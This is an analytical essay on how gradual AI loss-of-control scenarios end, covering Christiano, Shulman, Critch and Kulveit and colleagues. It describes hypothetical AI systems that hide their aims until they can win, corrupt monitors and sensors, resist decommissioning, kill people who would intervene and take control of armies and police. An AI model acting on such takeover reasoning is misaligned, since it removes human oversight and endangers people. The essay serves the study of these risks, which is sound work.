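# How gradual AI loss-of-control stories end: the transfer of police and military power to machines

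## What is a gradual loss-of-control story, and why does it need an ending about force?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a hypothetical state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their society. Accounts of how it might come about differ mostly over speed. In an abrupt takeover, one AI system or a small group of them seizes power. In a gradual story, people lose influence through ordinary, widespread use of AI. Firms, ministries and private citizens hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and no single handover looks like a seizure of power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano published an early story of this kind in 2019, and others have followed.

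The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The report describes wide disagreement among experts. Some think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others take even human extinction seriously. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Passive loss of control overlaps with gradual loss of control but is not the same, since a society could grow over-reliant on AI for decades and then suddenly lose its army to systems that actively refuse orders.

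Much of the worry about active loss of control rests on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intended. This can happen because the training goal is a poor stand-in for what developers want, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

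In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of properties that would help a system gain power against its developers' wishes, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". The label, which is not a probability, means that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, above all that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. The studies cover systems released up to mid-2025, and the review leaves out passive loss of control. Gradual stories rest far more on arguments about incentives and institutions than on experiments, but a story that ends with machines disobeying also depends on whether AI systems have the properties these experiments test for.

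### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about AI catastrophe, one sudden and one slow. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It removes the humans who might switch it off and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller, survivable disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which together change the climate even though no single emission matters much.

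Under the decisive hypothesis, a catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, reaches almost every part of society through the networks that connect them, and accelerates in one direction because nothing counteracts it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, it starts with many unremarkable systems in many places, spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and grows as separate disruptions make one another worse. Kasirzadeh traces these effects through the economic, political and military parts of the global system, so the account already includes the armed forces as one of the places where damage accumulates.

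Her accumulative hypothesis partly overlaps with the gradual story. She counts crime and deliberate misuse among the accumulating harms, whereas a gradual story, as the term is used here, is driven by ordinary use. Her path also ends in collapse, while other authors describe a society that keeps working, perhaps very well, after people have stopped steering it. The best-known example, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated power grab by AI systems, and that economic growth might hide the loss as it happened.

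"Gradual" describes the build-up, and the ending can still be fast. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The move to automated trading that allowed this had taken years. The precedent is limited, since the market recovered the same day and nobody lost the power to regulate it, but it shows how a slow change in who makes decisions can make a very quick event possible.

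### Coercive power, and the difference between authority and control

Force enters these stories mainly through the state. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people use force too, but either illegally, as muggers do, or with the law's permission, as nightclub bouncers do. Coercive power is a broader concept, meaning the ability to make people comply through physical force or a credible threat of it. In a modern state, most of it lies with the security forces, which include armies, police, guards and intelligence services.

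This power is usually out of sight. Kulveit and colleagues note that even keeping order and collecting taxes depend more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. A tax office sends letters, and if those fail, the state can send bailiffs, then the police, and in the last resort soldiers. Few taxpayers ever face any of them, but people would take the letters less seriously if everyone knew that the police would not come.

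The right to send the police does not guarantee that they will come. A substitute teacher has the same right as the regular teacher to tell pupils to sit down. If they keep throwing things, she has nominal authority, the formal right to give orders, but lacks effective control, the ability to have orders carried out. The class still sits down for the regular teacher, who may have no more physical means of making them do so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts school teachers and governments among those who can be in control without the physical levers that an engineer has over a power plant. A president is in much the same position as the teacher, since she does not drive the tanks herself.

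In Chile, President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in the congressional elections of March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and 17 years of military dictatorship followed. Chin uses the coup as a precedent for sudden loss of control, with a covertly coordinated human conspiracy standing in for a scheming AI. It illustrates equally well how a gradual story could end, because Allende's formal position and electoral support did not help him once the people who held the weapons stopped obeying.

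Several writers on gradual change expect that in civilian government, too, people will keep formal authority after they lose effective control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine countries in which citizens still vote and politicians still appear to decide, while AI systems advise on which laws to pass, draft them and carry out much of what they require. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep voting rights and formal authority after actual power has moved to automated processes that their participation does not affect. For the security forces, the corresponding moment is the final transfer, the point in a story at which people lose control of coercive power, possibly without any change to the constitution.

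### Why can people not take control back by force?

In a gradual story, people lose economic influence, and political influence with it, as AI takes over their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and about 60 per cent of it pays for labour. People steer production by spending money, which they earn mostly by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and human spending directs less of what the economy makes. Strikes lose their leverage when an employer can replace the strikers with software. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to their citizens. This already happens in some oil states, where the ruler can use oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the people who matter.

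People who have lost most of their economic and political influence may still command soldiers and police. Unless something else has changed, generals still take orders from human ministers. A company of infantry can occupy a data centre however little of the national income goes to human workers. A parliament with loyal police can cancel property rights, confiscate the profits of automated firms and cut off their electricity. States have done comparable things to human owners many times. As long as people command these forces, their loss of influence looks reversible. An author who wants the loss to be permanent has to explain why people cannot use the forces to reverse it.

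*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it. Handing decisions to machines does not establish the second loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanence needs its own argument. An obedient army is the crudest means of restoring human influence, and perhaps the last that a desperate government would try, but it too must be gone before disempowerment is permanent.

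In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection: both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that the feedback loops in their accounts only ever make matters worse, whereas people who see a threat coming organise, resist and sometimes change the course of a technology. Jedlička is concerned more with social conflict in general than with armed force, but his objection is hardest to answer where force is involved. Consumers might plausibly drift into dependence without a fight, since each choice is small and convenient, but this is harder to believe of a general staff, whose profession is to notice threats and plan against them.

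The possible answers are these:

- The security forces disobey: the machines that have replaced soldiers and police stop taking orders from people, or turn on them.
- The security forces fail, because so many automated systems break down together that orders no longer have any effect.
- People are deceived and do not learn in time that they need to act, since the information they would act on comes from AI systems.
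- People never try, whether because life is comfortable, because the loss is too slow to alarm anyone or because they cannot agree that the moment has come.
- Force has ceased to matter: soldiers could capture every data centre and would then find that society cannot feed or run itself without the AI systems inside.

An ending can combine several of these, and deception works especially well as preparation for the others. Chin and colleagues' account of control offers a way to check the list for obvious gaps. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they name four conditions for it. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working cycle of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the organisation through which they act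 must have goals close enough to their own. Disobedient forces break the last condition. Deception interferes with sensing, breakdown prevents intervention, and people who never try have given up the goal or never reach the decision. If society depends on the machines for its survival, people lack the capacity to get what they want through violence. The match is rough, but each condition corresponds to at least one answer.

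The answers also require different things of the AI systems. Armies that rebel, and advisers that lie on their own account, require misaligned and fairly capable systems. A general breakdown requires only faults that many systems share, and Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The ending in which people never try to take back control could happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks, since, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a whole society can drift away from human interests while every system follows its instructions. Evidence that AI systems deceive their developers is therefore directly relevant to some endings and barely relevant to others.

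They also differ in whether anyone could date the final transfer. A mutiny happens at a known time, but if nobody gives the security forces an order that they might refuse, nominal authority and effective control look identical from outside, and the transfer could go undiscovered for years. Military AI may be especially prone to this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small decreases in human control could escape notice until people have already ceded their authority, and it calls for research into detecting the loss earlier.

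## How does Christiano's 2019 story end?

Paul Christiano (2019) posted *What failure looks like*, a story in two parts, on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. In his story, society has put AI to work almost everywhere before anything goes badly wrong. He wanted to replace the stock image of AI catastrophe, an abrupt takeover by one malicious machine, because he thought real failure would probably look different.

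The story describes what Christiano thought most likely if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also expected the story to fit less well the faster AI progressed. Very fast progress would leave little time for wide deployment, so the same problems would occur inside a single laboratory.

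### Part I: measurable goals displace real ones

Part I starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well society pursues the two kinds of goals. Society gets better at reaching the goals it can measure, and human reasoning about what is worth wanting has less and less effect on society's direction.

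Christiano's example from law enforcement is a police force that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first, it can presumably improve both figures by preventing crime. Eventually it improves them by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. The public loses control of the force without any officer or machine having to disobey, because the force is still doing what its targets reward. Similarly, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have.

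For a while, people notice such problems and fix them with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. As the systems grow more complex, the problems become too hard to fix by unaided human reasoning, so people rely on more trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, together oppose large attempts at reform.

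Part I mentions military power only as a reason not to stop. Christiano writes that some states may slow down sharply, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In the other states, people get richer for a while, and educated observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. In this ending, which he calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

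Part I does not explain why the loss would be permanent. A government whose police software games the complaint statistics might still be able to send officers to shut the software down. Christiano appears to have reached a similar view. In the comments, a reader called Mau quotes a later remark of his to the effect that misaligned power-seeking, the subject of Part II, is the main way the problem gets locked in.

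### Part II: systems that behave well while it pays

An influence-seeking system, in Christiano's sense, tends to preserve and expand its own influence. His everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns exist, they tend to spread and can dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them.

Training could produce AI systems like this by accident. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score on some task. In a later comment, Christiano imagines a capable system that aims to have many paperclips in the very long run. It can work out that a good score now will help it get paperclips later, so it earns a good score, and training preserves it. The developers cannot distinguish it from one that shares their aims by looking at the score alone.

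Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to profit from scheming. Christiano doubted that this protection would last, because if a sophisticated system still had an imperfect grasp of its goal, making it slightly more influence-seeking could improve its score as much as correcting the goal would. In the comments, Jan Kulveit, who later led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered another reason for optimism: influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the task, so developers who penalise wasted computation might partly suppress it. Christiano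 himself thought influence-seeking would very plausibly appear by default. He considered it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

Influence-seeking behaviour would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice and straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls attempts to suppress such behaviour "immune systems", and says that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is checking. Human inspectors lose that advantage once AI systems are more sophisticated than they are, so developers have to automate the inspection too. But training the automated watchdog with machine learning can produce influence-seeking for the same reasons. For example, if a city gave an AI monitor the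 authority to ground its police drones, and the monitor was itself influence-seeking, the city would have given it control of the drones.

### Why small failures may not serve as a warning

Early on, influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by being useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and generally look harmless. Now and then one fails badly. Christiano imagines an automated company that disappears with the money, and a law enforcement system that abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself when people discover its bad behaviour and try to decommission it.

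Christiano expects people to understand the general danger but to have trouble judging its size. Countermeasures may be expensive, so a serious response may have to wait for a warning shot, a failure bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. If engineers are good at catching small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one. For example, if a patrol system barricaded itself in a depot and the supplier fixed the fault within a day, the police department could reasonably conclude that such faults are manageable and buy more patrol systems.

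The argument is plausible, but it makes the story hard to test. We would expect to see a long run of small, well-handled failures if Christiano were right, but also if the danger were under control. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out whether the repairs change the systems' goals or only teach them to avoid the behaviour that got them caught.

### The point of no recovery

The turning point in Part II comes when people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. Before this point, an influence-seeking system has good reason to behave, because people will restore order and get rid of it if it misbehaves. After this point, Christiano argues, the system can gain more by controlling what remains after a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate with human institutions, so it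 stops behaving as intended.

The point at which a country could no longer recover from a failure of its machines depends on circumstances as well as technology. A country might manage without automated supply lines for two weeks in peacetime but not for two days in a war. Christiano therefore expects the catastrophe to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible. A country can pass this point without any visible change, because the machines do the same work as the day before and only the consequences of a failure are different.

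### The first ending: a cascade

In the ending that Christiano calls "going out with a bang", a local shock pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike their training, where machine learning systems tend to be less reliable. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and those fail too. People make matters worse because they are frightened and because the incentives that normally keep institutions running have broken down. The result is a great deal of obvious destruction and no opportunity to correct course. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and probably expensive effort, made beforehand, to depend less on brittle machines.

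To someone living through it, the cascade might look like the breakdown of any complicated system, or like a war, since many people would probably sympathise with the AI systems. To Christiano, the important difference from an ordinary breakdown is that the survivors would still face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of, whereas engineers rebuilding a power grid after a storm face no opposition.

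Christiano combines two causes. Some systems fail unintentionally because they meet conditions they cannot handle. Others deliberately stop cooperating because they no longer benefit from it, and these may be working extremely well. Malfunction can explain how so much could break at once, but not why people would be unable to restore control, since broken machines don't hold on to power. Deliberate disobedience can explain that, but only if the disobedient systems can defeat or outlast whatever forces people still command. *What failure looks like* does not describe what the armies do during the cascade.

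### The second ending: an ignored order

In the other ending, which Christiano says is possible only if humanity lasts long enough, people lose control without a visible catastrophe. As police forces, government departments and militaries become more automated, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day the leaders discover that they control these institutions only in name. In Christiano's example, military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They may panic and respond strongly, but the response may run into the same problem, and by then it may be too late to regain control.

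This is an ending because the human response fails. Suppose a defence minister orders an automated brigade back to its barracks and the vehicles stay where they are. She tells the military police to disarm it, but their vehicles depend on automated systems too, and they don't move either. In a human mutiny she could look for units that had stayed loyal, but here she may have none strong enough to matter. If she still had a few thousand human soldiers with weapons that worked without the network, the ignored order would start a fight that she might win.

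The order reveals the loss of control but need not cause it, because the final transfer may have happened years earlier without anyone noticing. Christiano also allows for bloodless revolutions, in which influence-seeking systems get their way legally or by deceiving people. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, could easily imagine a takeover that relied mostly on persuasion.

This ending resembles an abrupt takeover more than the rest of the story does. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that it matches the sequence in Nick Bostrom's work, in which a machine prepares covertly, behaves well until it is strong enough and then turns on its makers. Zack M. Davis read Part II as the same turn made piecemeal by different systems across society. On either reading, Christiano's version is distinguished by the long period beforehand in which people voluntarily put the machines in place.

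The economist Robin Hanson doubts that trusting capable agents could end so badly. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he treats Christiano's worry as a case of the agency problem, which arises when someone pays an agent for help and cannot see everything the agent knows and does. He says economists have studied such relationships at length without finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He adds that their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest losses. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with a more capable adviser.

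Hanson's objection has some force against Part I, where courts and police can still in principle restrain an agent who cheats, but less against the ignored order. A young queen can risk hiring a brilliant treasurer partly because her guards will arrest him if he steals, and in Christiano's ending the guards are the same kind of agent as the treasurer. Hanson himself lists hidden actions and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agents harder to manage, and Part II depends on both.

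### Shulman and Christiano on robot armies

The essay gives the military so little space that some readers thought it had no part in the story. Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from advanced AI, objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing misled people into thinking no robot armies take over the world. On Shulman's reading, every effective army would by then be robotic, so in a conflict with humanity, AI systems would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome.

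Shulman's evidence was a Vox article, which he credits to Dylan Matthews, about the essay. The passages he quotes present the first scenario as human irrelevance, and describe a breakdown after which persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow. The article takes "influence" to mean influence over other people, such as a founder's influence over investors or a campaigner's over members of Congress. Shulman thought this was clearly wrong. In his account, systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, as living things do, and where conflict with humans would bring them more power, robot armies can end up taking over.

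Christiano agreed that the Vox article had misunderstood him and that his use of the word "influence" was partly to blame. He wrote that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence, but knew it was not what people would think of when they read the word. He kept "influence" because he found it more specific than "power" and less likely to start an argument about what power is. He also agreed that robot armies are an important aspect of Part II, which he said really is more like *Terminator*.

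Christiano resisted making the armies the centre of the story. He argued that failure should come soon after it becomes possible, and that AI systems have easier ways to succeed than winning a clean war against a united humanity. Failure would therefore probably come before any robot army could win such a war. He worried that a story about that war might lead readers to conclude that political unity and stability would solve the problem, when he thought they would only delay it. He thought people would be in trouble with or without a robot army. Shulman accepted that AI systems could act earlier and by other means, since humanity is not united. He replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force on every path, and that saying so helps people understand the end state. Christiano conceded that he had communicated the end state badly and that phrases like "lots of obvious destruction"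 were an understatement. He stood by the line about military leaders whose order is ignored.

Christiano and Shulman disagreed more about Part I. Christiano did not think robot armies were a short-term concern there, because developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people. One simple method would be to train a system to take actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. Once society had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problems would be too complicated for people to understand. Shulman reminded him that he had described how such a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that in cases where people fail, he expected them typically to solve enough of the problem to prevent anything so blatant for a long time, partly with the help of other AI systems. He expected this protection to break down eventually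 too, and agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong.

Christiano left the takeover out of his story, though it follows soon after, because he wanted to describe the last period in which people could still have prevented the outcome. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late, and he thought a sensible observer would blame the earlier moment when events got out of control. He also worried that people who picture killer robots underestimate the technical problem, because they assume the hard part is giving a machine a goal that rules out killing everyone. Shulman doubted that the period between the loss of control and the takeover would last. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. If they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose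 nearly everything.

By the end of the exchange, the two largely agreed about who would end up controlling the weapons. Shulman made the stronger case about what the essay should have said, since a reader who thinks that people still command working armies has no reason to believe that the loss is permanent. Christiano's point about timing still holds. AI control of the armies may be what makes the loss permanent, but the last good opportunity to prevent it came earlier, in decisions that had little to do with weapons.

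### What the story leaves unexplained

Neither the essay nor the exchange explains who armed the AI systems. Christiano writes only that militaries become more automated, but people must have replaced soldiers with machines and then kept too few soldiers in reserve to overpower them. The closest thing to a motive in the essay is the remark that states which slow down fall behind militarily. Shulman's comment mentions two routes, in which AI systems come to control existing military power or create their own. Officers and legislators would have many chances to object if an army bought autonomous vehicles over twenty years, while an AI system that built its own weapons would need factories and materials, and would have to keep people from noticing or stopping it.

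The AI researcher Richard Ngo later went back to the essay for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it very vague. He asked whether a failure would be irrecoverable only if AI controlled militaries, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Because the essay didn't answer these questions, he became less confident in the scenario. Rohin Shah, another commenter, agreed that the essay had little concrete detail, but thought that Part II was still a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

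Ngo's question about cooperation exposes a gap in the argument from incentives. An influence-seeking system gains by disobeying only if people cannot recover, which depends largely on how many other systems disobey. If only one automated brigade ignores its orders, the others can destroy it. In the cascade, the initial shock might set off many systems at once. The story of the ignored order has no such shock, and Christiano doesn't say how the systems that refuse the order could count on the rest to refuse the next one. Ngo and the commenter Wei Dai debated whether the most influential systems would police the others instead.

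## How do other gradual stories end?

Two years after *What failure looks like*, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which has far more about weapons. The machines in it have less reason to wonder whether other machines will join them, because nearly all of them have learned the same goal, which is to ensure that no human ever sees a report of trouble.

AI researchers call it a failure of outer alignment when the training goal is wrong, and a failure of inner alignment when the system learns a different goal, as the influence-seeking systems of the 2019 story do. In the 2021 story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, and the systems pursue what people trained them to pursue. But people could only train them to make things look good to human judges, even with cameras, audits and other AI systems helping the judges.

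This story was not Christiano's main forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, alignment is harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is still worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three measures.

### An army that its commanders cannot understand

The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, and design new factories and the robots that go in them. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in a war, since people could not follow a fight between two drone forces. American defence officials are scared because they have no idea what a war would now look like. Their top priority is still to keep the American boom as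 fast as China's, because falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

Soon people can no longer judge a factory design or a battle plan by studying it, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, and American cities come through elaborate war games unharmed. In one early war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can make everything look fine by corrupting the communications coming out of it. The trainers easily fix this by checking satellites and other indicators as well as those communications. Such repairs work, but they also train the systems to avoid anything that people will eventually find out about, which is slightly different from training them to defend the city.

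Eventually, automated procurement systems buy the army's equipment from fully automated contractors, and even the people in charge of the army can't understand it. Christiano writes that people at this stage still understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts figure out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and great products, and it isn't clear what the harm is.

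Policing passes to machines in the same way. Drones become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to a legal person, so every city needs automated defences. Governments see the worst of this coming and prevent it with rules that make attacks easier to trace. The rules rely on many cameras, complicated bookkeeping and inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. Automated regulators and law enforcement run this system, and people know only that they end up fairly safe. They judge treaties between states in much the same way, by the fact that nobody is dying.

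By now, the safeguards against private armies are maintained by AI systems whose only real goal is that no problem gets reported. An inspector who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system. She can take the factory apart, but she finds huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose she can't work out. Some AI auditors tell her there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always tell her there is one, but can't demonstrate it in a way she would understand. People have heard so many false alarms that they are numb to them.

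In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and no report shows it. Machines insert security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice easily. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who would try to intervene, and everyone else is dead or powerless.

The machines in Christiano's story pursue only good news, and they probably kill people because anyone who can repair a camera or restore the old training data can also produce bad news. Christiano doesn't say whether the machines that do the killing belong to the army, the police or a factory, and the story would be much the same in each case. Nobody has to give an order and see it ignored, as the generals do in his 2019 story. If a minister ordered drones to protect a data centre, she would presumably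 receive footage of them protecting it, whether or not they did. A battalion of loyal human infantry would help only if someone could work out where to send it.

An inspection system would seem to have a reason to expose the plot, since it could earn a large reward for doing so. In the story, the sceptical auditors do raise the alarm, but people can't tell a true alarm from a false one. This assumes that people can't understand the danger however the machines explain it. That is a strong assumption, and it becomes less plausible the more time people have. Christiano centred the story on a world that goes from "kind of weird" to the end in about three years. He guessed that the real figure would be between three and thirty years, and thought that a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

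Armed force would matter more in a variation that he mentions briefly. If the systems had some other goal and were behaving well only to gain power, as in the 2019 story, they would only need to stop people from taking back the resources that AI controls, and wouldn't need to corrupt the sensors. He expected failure to come somewhat earlier in that case. He also doubted that society would be as competent and unified as the story requires. He thought it worth working out another kind of story, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft so widely that civilisation collapses before events can unfold in such an orderly way.

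### Factories that nobody can shut down

Christiano had written his story some months before he posted it, when he was reminded to do so by a similar one from Andrew Critch. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several versions of a story called the Production Web. In the first, companies adopt AI tools that can do a manager's job, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. They replace nearly all their human workers, on very generous retirement terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

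Each company is more or less maximising production in its own sector. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a useful paper trail. Board members start to wonder whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Suing the companies is difficult because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

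In this version, Critch says almost nothing about force beyond the word "well-defended". He doesn't explain whether the defences are guards, drones or walls, who allowed the companies to build them, or what the army was doing at the time.

A later version better explains why the army doesn't intervene. Banks and regulators keep up for longer, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too, or fall behind. Some people appeal to officials to shut the Production Web down, but governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they do nothing. Even if the soldiers are human and perfectly loyal, seizing the factories could starve a large part of the population, perhaps including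 the soldiers' families.

Governments have fought civil wars over much less than human extinction, so the story depends on people becoming sure of the danger only when it is too late to win one. Until then, a civil war looks worse to them than the problem it is meant to solve. This is plausible during a long and comfortable decline, but less convincing at the very end, when people are running out of water. A government too weak to close a factory might still be able to guard a reservoir, and Critch doesn't describe how the companies get hold of the last reservoir.

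Critch would probably reply that such details don't matter much. His main claim concerns "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep walking and he catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the same way, competitive pressure to produce leads to the Production Web whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and shutting down one company or making one AI system safe would not be enough to stop it. On this view, a country that sent troops into its own factories might only move production abroad.

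The argument fits markets better than armies. A market has thousands of firms that can replace one another, but most countries have one army. If that army obeys an order to close the factories, there is no rival army to disobey and take its place.

Critch also tells a faster story, which takes about two years and deals with force much more directly. A company releases software for automated organisations that make deals in a digital currency, and within five months these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They secretly run news sites that portray them favourably. They build free houses, and give away cars and yachts to discourage homeowners from calling for regulation. Before anyone can organise against them, they have made deals to build large, well-defended facilities. At the start of the second year, one of them brokers an agreement with the leaders of every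 nuclear-armed country to get rid of nuclear weapons. Lethal drones are sent to some of the leaders to pressure them to comply, and the public celebrates the agreement.

That agreement is a clearer final transfer than anything in the slow versions. People give up their most destructive weapons, and almost everyone thinks this is wonderful news. Three of the organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet into sectors and fortify them against one another's machines, which also keeps people out.

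According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch estimated in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He lists armed conflict as a possible cause of death, alongside pollution and resource depletion.

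### States that no longer need their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, neither of which involves a battle or a refused order. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may live very well but have less and less influence. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to feed themselves.

Under relative disempowerment, the state looks excellent, with less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenues and better public services. But security forces that can use AI to predict crime can also predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. People therefore lose the ability to revolt, probably at a time when few of them want to.

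The paper describes several ways this loss of control could become absolute. The state might start to serve only its own survival and treat people as threats or inconveniences to manage. AI systems might write and interpret so much of the law that citizens couldn't understand it without AI assistance. Government bodies might see human decisions as slow or as a security risk, and arrange their procedures to avoid them. Citizens would then live under a new kind of totalitarian state, which might be very efficient by some measures.

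Nobody has to hand over any weapons in this ending. The police and the army belong to the state throughout, and they can keep carrying out its orders. The final transfer happens at some point as the government goes from using AI to making decisions that no longer depend on what any person wants, but Kulveit and colleagues don't say where that point is.

The early steps make human rulers more powerful. An automated police force gives a president more control over the population, and if she alone commands it, the country is a dictatorship. Its citizens have lost control to another human. For people in general to lose control, the president must lose it as well. In this account, politicians lose control by relying more and more on AI advice. That is easier to imagine of a busy parliament than of a dictator who checks on his security forces every day because he knows they are keeping him alive.

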